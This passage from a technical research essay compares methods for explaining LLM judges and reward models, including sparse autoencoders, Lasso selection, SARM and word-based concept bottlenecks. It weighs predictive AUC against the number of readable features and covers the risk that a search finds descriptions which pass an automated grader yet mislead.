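A perfect method, with 32 readable features and an AUC of 1, would cover an area of 16. The current frontier covers 2.84, or about 18% of that. Using the upper ends gives 3.40, or 21%. A new method with 15 readable features and an AUC of 0.75 would raise the area to 4.32, or 27%. The SAE with Lasso contributes only 0.06 to the area.

A method can increase the area without explaining anything more about the judge. For example, adding the bottleneck network's score to the plain SAE's 18 readable features would cover an area of 5.58, more than the hypothetical new method. A study that optimises both measures should therefore define $A$ as the AUC that the descriptions achieve on their own, so that adding a black-box score doesn't increase the area.

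### Three ways to pose the problem

The simplest formulation maximises the weighted sum $A + \lambda R$, where $\lambda$ is the amount of AUC a user would give up for one more readable feature. With the gpt-5.1 figures, any $\lambda$ below about 0.014 selects the bottleneck with an SAE, and any larger value selects the plain SAE. If the SAE with Lasso has only seven readable features, no value of $\lambda$ selects it, because it lies below the straight line between the other two. To be selected, it would need 17 readable features, the top of its range. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) note in *The Price of Interpretability* that a weighted sum cannot recover such non-convex parts of a frontier. Trying many values of $\lambda$ can therefore miss a compromise that a user would have chosen.

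Another formulation maximises $A$ subject to a minimum requirement, $R \ge r$. A developer who wants at least ten features to review would get the plain SAE, while one who needs only five would get the SAE with Lasso. Solving this for every $r$ recovers the whole frontier, including the parts that a weighted sum misses. Bertsimas and colleagues use this kind of constraint to define the price of interpretability, which is the accuracy a model loses as the requirement gets stricter.

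A single run can also search for the whole frontier, which Schneider and colleagues do for tables of data with an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps a population of 100 model configurations, creates new ones by mixing and randomly changing the settings of old ones, and retains those close to the frontier and well spread along it. The algorithm minimises prediction error and three other quantities: the share of features the model uses, the share of feature pairs that interact, and the share of features whose effect can change direction.

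On 20 classification tasks, the search covered a significantly larger hypervolume than four standard methods combined, though each of the four had as much computing time as the search. In 40% of runs, it found a model that dominated a tuned XGBoost, a widely used ensemble of decision trees. The comparison somewhat favours the search, because Schneider and colleagues count every feature in a standard XGBoost model as one whose effect can change direction, whether or not it does. Still, the best models from the search predicted about as well as XGBoost while using fewer features and interactions. A method designed only for prediction can evidently fall well inside the frontier, and the five methods for explaining judges could too, since none was designed to optimise both measures.

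### Why the count is hard to optimise

Schneider and colleagues can compute their three costs directly from a model. The number of readable features is much harder to optimize. Training a neural network relies on gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the goal. A feature either passes its test or fails, so a small change usually leaves the count unchanged, and the gradient is zero. Computing the count also requires one language model to write a description of each feature and another to grade that description.

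The count of readable features is also noisy. Suppose 100 versions of an SAE all have 18 readable features on average, but the measured count varies with a standard deviation of 2. The best version would appear to have about 23, so reporting its score would show an improvement of five features that doesn't exist. Retesting the selected versions on new pairs prevents this. Schneider and colleagues likewise re-evaluate their chosen models on data not used in the search.

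The third obstacle is the amount of work a search requires. Using Wedgwood and colleagues' test, a search that starts with 100 candidates and adds ten in each of 50 generations would need 19,200 descriptions and 1.92 million grader answers.

Researchers therefore optimise something easier to measure than the count. Sparsity is the usual choice, since a feature that is active on few pairs is often easier to describe. Another option is low redundancy, which one could encourage by penalising features with strongly correlated activations. But a method can satisfy these substitutes and still produce few readable features. The SAE on the bottleneck layer, for example, is built to be sparse but has only 4–6. A reasonable compromise is to use the substitutes to discard most candidates, then apply the more demanding test only to the rest.

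The count also ignores how a person would read the features. Bertsimas and colleagues start from the observation that people take in a model one step at a time, so the incomplete models along the way should make sense too. In their toy example, the best formula for a child's age adds 2.12 times height and subtracts 0.94 times weight (both on a standard scale), with an error of 0.25. Someone who reads the height term first has a partial formula with an error of 1.13. Someone who starts with weight has an error of 4.74, worse than the 2.04 from using neither, because heavier children are generally older and the weight term alone points the wrong way. Their measure of difficulty adds up the errors along the path:

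$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma^k c_k$$

Here $c_k$ is the error after $k$ steps. A large $\gamma$ favours short explanations, and a small one favours explanations whose first steps are accurate.

The same measure could rank explanations of a judge. Two sets might each have 18 readable features and the same AUC, but the first five features of one set could already predict most verdicts. If features such as concrete rules and numbered lists are correlated, one of them could also get a negative weight in the full regression even though the judge generally favours responses that have it.

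### Selecting from features that already have descriptions

The number of features is the easiest thing to change. When Movva and colleagues went from 32 features to 128, the number that were both readable and distinct rose from about 13 to 37, although their share fell. Wedgwood and colleagues apply Lasso before they know which features are readable. Researchers could guarantee readability by first describing all 128 features and discarding those that fail a readability test, then letting Lasso choose from the rest. Testing all 128 would take 12,800 grader answers, and the results could be reused for every judge because the features don't depend on the verdicts.

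If the 32 selected features all passed a second test but predicted no better than the plain SAE, with an AUC of 0.61, the frontier's area would rise to 4.38. This is slightly larger than the area with the hypothetical method that has 15 readable features and an AUC of 0.75. Many users would still prefer the hypothetical method, so the area is a poor basis for choosing a method, though it is convenient for summarizing progress.

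A brief search in October 2026 found no study that traces a frontier of this kind for LLM judges. The closest, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), is about detectors of AI-written text. It applies SAEs to the internal activations of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model, and has another model describe each feature before any are selected. To score a description, a model reads it along with 50 documents and predicts how strongly the feature activates on each. The score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the real activations. Only features that score above a threshold go into a logistic regression with a Lasso penalty, and raising the threshold shows how accuracy changes with readability.

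The table gives AUCs with all features and with only those that score above 0.7. The familiar texts resemble the training data, and the unfamiliar ones come from a separate test set.

| Source of the features | Familiar, all | Familiar, above 0.7 | Unfamiliar, all | Unfamiliar, above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, existing SAEs | 0.971 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.882 |
| Original model, SAEs adapted to the texts | 0.978 | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.953 |
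| Model trained as a detector, adapted SAEs | 0.995 | 0.992 | 0.831 | 0.824 |

Removing the less readable features lowers the AUC by between 0.003 and 0.06. Adapting the SAEs to the texts makes this drop smaller, especially on unfamiliar texts, where it shrinks from 0.06 to less than 0.01. A Gemma model trained directly as a detector, with no SAE, has an AUC of 0.998 on familiar texts and 0.856 on unfamiliar ones. The readable features almost match it on familiar texts, and those from the original model do better than it on unfamiliar ones.

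The loss is likely to be larger for judges. Many of the detector's best features respond to a single word or punctuation mark, which is easy to describe, while a judge may weigh how well an answer fits the request. The method also requires a model's internal activations, and gpt-5.1's are not public. Researchers could instead run the prompts and responses through an open model and use its activations to predict gpt-5.1's verdicts. The method in the first row of the table has this design, since Dugan and colleagues trained only the regression weights.

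### Training an SAE on both goals

Lasso can only choose among features that already exist. To let the verdicts shape the features while keeping the SAE's structure, one could train it to minimise a combined loss:

$$\lVert e_\Delta - \hat e_\Delta \rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda \ln \Pr(\text{actual verdict} \mid z)$$

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the embedding difference, and the second is the log loss of a regression on the SAE's activations. When $\lambda = 0$, the loss is that of a plain SAE. As $\lambda$ grows, training trades some accuracy in rebuilding the difference for better prediction of the judge. Wedgwood and colleagues did not test this method.

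Joint training should produce fewer redundant features than the bottleneck network, where all 32 units can measure the same mixture. Rebuilding the embedding difference requires features to cover different directions, so a duplicate feature is wasted. However, people may still be unable to name those directions.

How much AUC joint training could add depends on the AUC of a logistic regression on the full embedding difference, which was not among the five methods compared. The SAE's encoder only takes weighted sums of the same difference and sets small activations to zero, so its AUC is unlikely to be much higher than the regression's. For human choices, the SAE features' AUC was already only about 0.01 below the regression's. If the regression came close to the bottleneck's AUC for gpt-5.1, joint training could close most of the gap between the SAE and the bottleneck. Otherwise the encoder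 would also need the prompt or hidden layers, and its features might become as hard to describe as the bottleneck's. Fitting the regression takes minutes, so it should be done before any joint training.

A large $\lambda$ is also risky because one feature could become an overall score for the judge's preferences while the others kept rebuilding the embedding, which would bring back the loophole in the area. Computing the AUC without the most predictive feature would reveal this.

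### An SAE inside the reward model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build features into the model that does the scoring. Their system, SARM, starts from a Llama 3 language model. They train an SAE on activations from the middle layer, taken only at the end of each sentence so that the features reflect whole passages more than single words. They then remove the layers above it, freeze the SAE's encoder, and train the layers below it, together with a linear output, on 80,000 preference pairs. The reward for a response is a weighted sum of feature activations:

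$$r = \sum_i w_i z_i$$

The largest SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 71.8 for the conventional reward model Skywork-Llama-8B and 72.3 for GPT-4.1. Training the SAE on every token instead of sentence endings reduced SARM's score to 71.5, and giving the encoder random starting weights reduced it to 68.4. The pretrained features therefore help, but most of SARM's ability doesn't depend on them. Even with random starting weights, SARM beat two of the conventional reward models in the comparison.

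SARM is good evidence that an SAE layer need not make a reward model less accurate. We don't know where it sits on the frontier, because Zhang and colleagues show examples of described features but don't report how many pass a test. The number of features also makes its rewards hard to interpret. In the smaller models, each reward is a sum of up to 144 active features, compared with about four per pair in the SAE of Wedgwood and colleagues.

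Reducing that number might have little effect on the overall score. In an extended version of the paper, released under the same title, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) varied the number of active features from 48 to 240, and the overall score stayed between 62.0 and 62.9. Changing the total number of features from 8 to 32 times the width of the model's layers also made little difference, with scores from 62.5 to 63.9. The SAE's position mattered far more, as the score was 36.2 at layer 7 and 62.5 at layer 14. However, scores on individual parts of the benchmark changed more than the overall score did. Between 48 and 240 active features, one fell from 82.8 to 70.8 while another rose from 51.8 to 58.6. They didn't test fewer than 48 active features, which is still too many for a person to follow.

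To explain an existing judge, researchers could train SARM on gpt-5.1's verdicts instead of the preference data. However, training the layers below the encoder on the verdicts can change what each feature responds to. The network could then pass its overall score through features whose descriptions seem specific, as the bottleneck might. Freezing those layers and training only the weights $w_i$ would prevent this. Freezing may reduce predictiveness only slightly, since for the text detectors, the original model with existing SAEs had an AUC of 0.971 on familiar texts, compared with 0.995 after training the model.

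### Starting from words

The methods so far learn numerical features and then look for descriptions of them. A bottleneck whose concepts are written in words avoids the search for descriptions. A language model generates concepts, a reader labels the pairs with them, and a regression predicts the verdicts from the labels. The language model then generates more concepts from pairs that the regression gets wrong, and the new concepts stay only if they improve prediction on held-out pairs. Every feature has a description from the start, so only prediction is left to improve.

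That problem may still be hard, since NLParam, which revises its descriptions in a similar way, predicted less well than HypotheSAEs. If concepts are repeatedly tested on the same held-out pairs, useless concepts will eventually pass. The testing also requires a lot of labelling. Trying 200 concepts on 10,000 pairs takes two million answers, about as many as the evolutionary search.

Arnaudo and colleagues describe a variant for scoring essays, CVs and research papers. It gathers the qualities that a judge cites and merges them into a fixed number of features. The judge then compares items on one feature at a time. A Bradley–Terry model turns these comparisons into a score for each item on each feature, so that the gap between two items' scores predicts which one wins. An item's feature scores are then combined into an overall score. The overall score is easy to break down by feature, but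 it may differ from the verdict the judge gives when asked for an overall preference. The AUC of the overall score as a predictor of those verdicts would measure the difference.

Any readable model can also include preferences that depend on the request, but the list of these preferences can quickly become too long to read. To control this, Schneider and colleagues divide the features into groups and allow interactions only within a group. They can also require every feature in a group to push the prediction in one direction. For a judge, one group might contain "refuses" and "the request is harmful", with every other feature on its own. With 18 response features, the explanation would then have 17 plain statements and one conditional one. The direction rule could not apply to the group with refusals, since the effect of refusing can reverse depending on the request.

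### Reporting what the readable part leaves out

If no readable model comes close to the bottleneck's AUC, one can keep both and report how much each contributes:

$$\text{score} = \sum_j \beta_j g_j + h(p, r_A, r_B)$$

The sum uses labels from the descriptions, and $h$ is a neural network that takes the prompt and both responses as input. The readable part should be fitted first and then frozen, and the network should be trained only to correct the readable part's errors. If both were trained together, the network could learn the same preferences as the readable features and make their weights meaningless.

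Even then, there is no single correct way to calculate the readable part's share of the predictive gain. Suppose the readable part has an AUC of 0.61 alone, the network has 0.81 alone, and together they have 0.82, a gain of 0.32 over chance (0.5). The readable part achieves 0.11 of that gain by itself, or 34%, but adding it to the network improves the AUC by only 0.01, or 3%. Both figures are correct, and they differ because the network has already learned most of the predictive information in the descriptions. A reader can use the 34% to judge how well the descriptions predict on their own, while a developer can use the 3% to judge how much they would add to a black box.

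The combined model can also flag individual verdicts that the descriptions don't explain, which are those where $h$ reverses the choice the readable part would have made. A person could then read the pair to see what the descriptions missed. For the flatmate pair, this could reveal that the fine decided the verdict. The proposer in a word-based bottleneck could also use the flagged pairs to suggest new descriptions.

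### Descriptions that pass and mislead

Optimising against an automated test makes its weaknesses matter more, because the search will favour features that score well because of them. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that activates on the word "Tom" only when it follows "Hello". If the dataset contains no other uses of "Tom", the description "the word Tom" would get a perfect score despite being too broad. In an informal check, about half of their features had nearly exact descriptions, and the rest had this problem to varying degrees. Similarly, a preference feature that responds to numbered lists only in practical advice could pass as "uses numbered lists" if the test pairs contain few lists elsewhere. Testing on more pairs from the same dataset would not expose the mistake.

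A feature's description can fit its examples loosely, as one of SARM's features shows. GPT-4o summarised it as communication, privacy and ethical considerations, with no clear deviations. One of the paper's three example passages is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask", which has nothing to do with ethics.

A search may also favour features that are clear and predictive but unimportant. The detectors of Dugan and colleagues separated human peer reviews from AI-written ones almost perfectly using features that score above 0.7. One of the strongest signs of human writing was a closing parenthesis followed by a full stop or similar mark, which appeared in 45,779 human reviews and 30 AI-written ones. These detectors would score close to the best possible on both AUC and readability, but Dugan and colleagues suspect that accidental differences in the dataset make the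 task artificially easy. Clear descriptions at least let someone notice such a feature and remove it.

They also tested their descriptions by editing texts. A language model rewrote each document to remove one described feature, and they compared the change in the detector's output with the change implied by the feature's contribution. The rank correlation was 0.69–0.81 for peer reviews and 0.36–0.62 for general texts. Keeping only features that score above 0.7 raised the correlation in all six comparisons, so the automated score is informative. But with the existing SAEs on general texts, the share of features whose removal moved the output in the expected direction fell from 65% to 60% after filtering, where chance would give about 50%.

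Dugan and colleagues used the score once, as a filter. A search that tries hundreds of feature sets would select much more strongly for high scores, so the final check needs evidence that the search has never used. For a judge, that evidence could come from an editing test like theirs, with people checking a sample of the answers. The rewriter and grader would come from companies that supplied neither the describer nor the original grader. If the automated count rises during the search but the results of these checks don't improve, the search is finding descriptions that pass the original grader without giving people more information about the judge.
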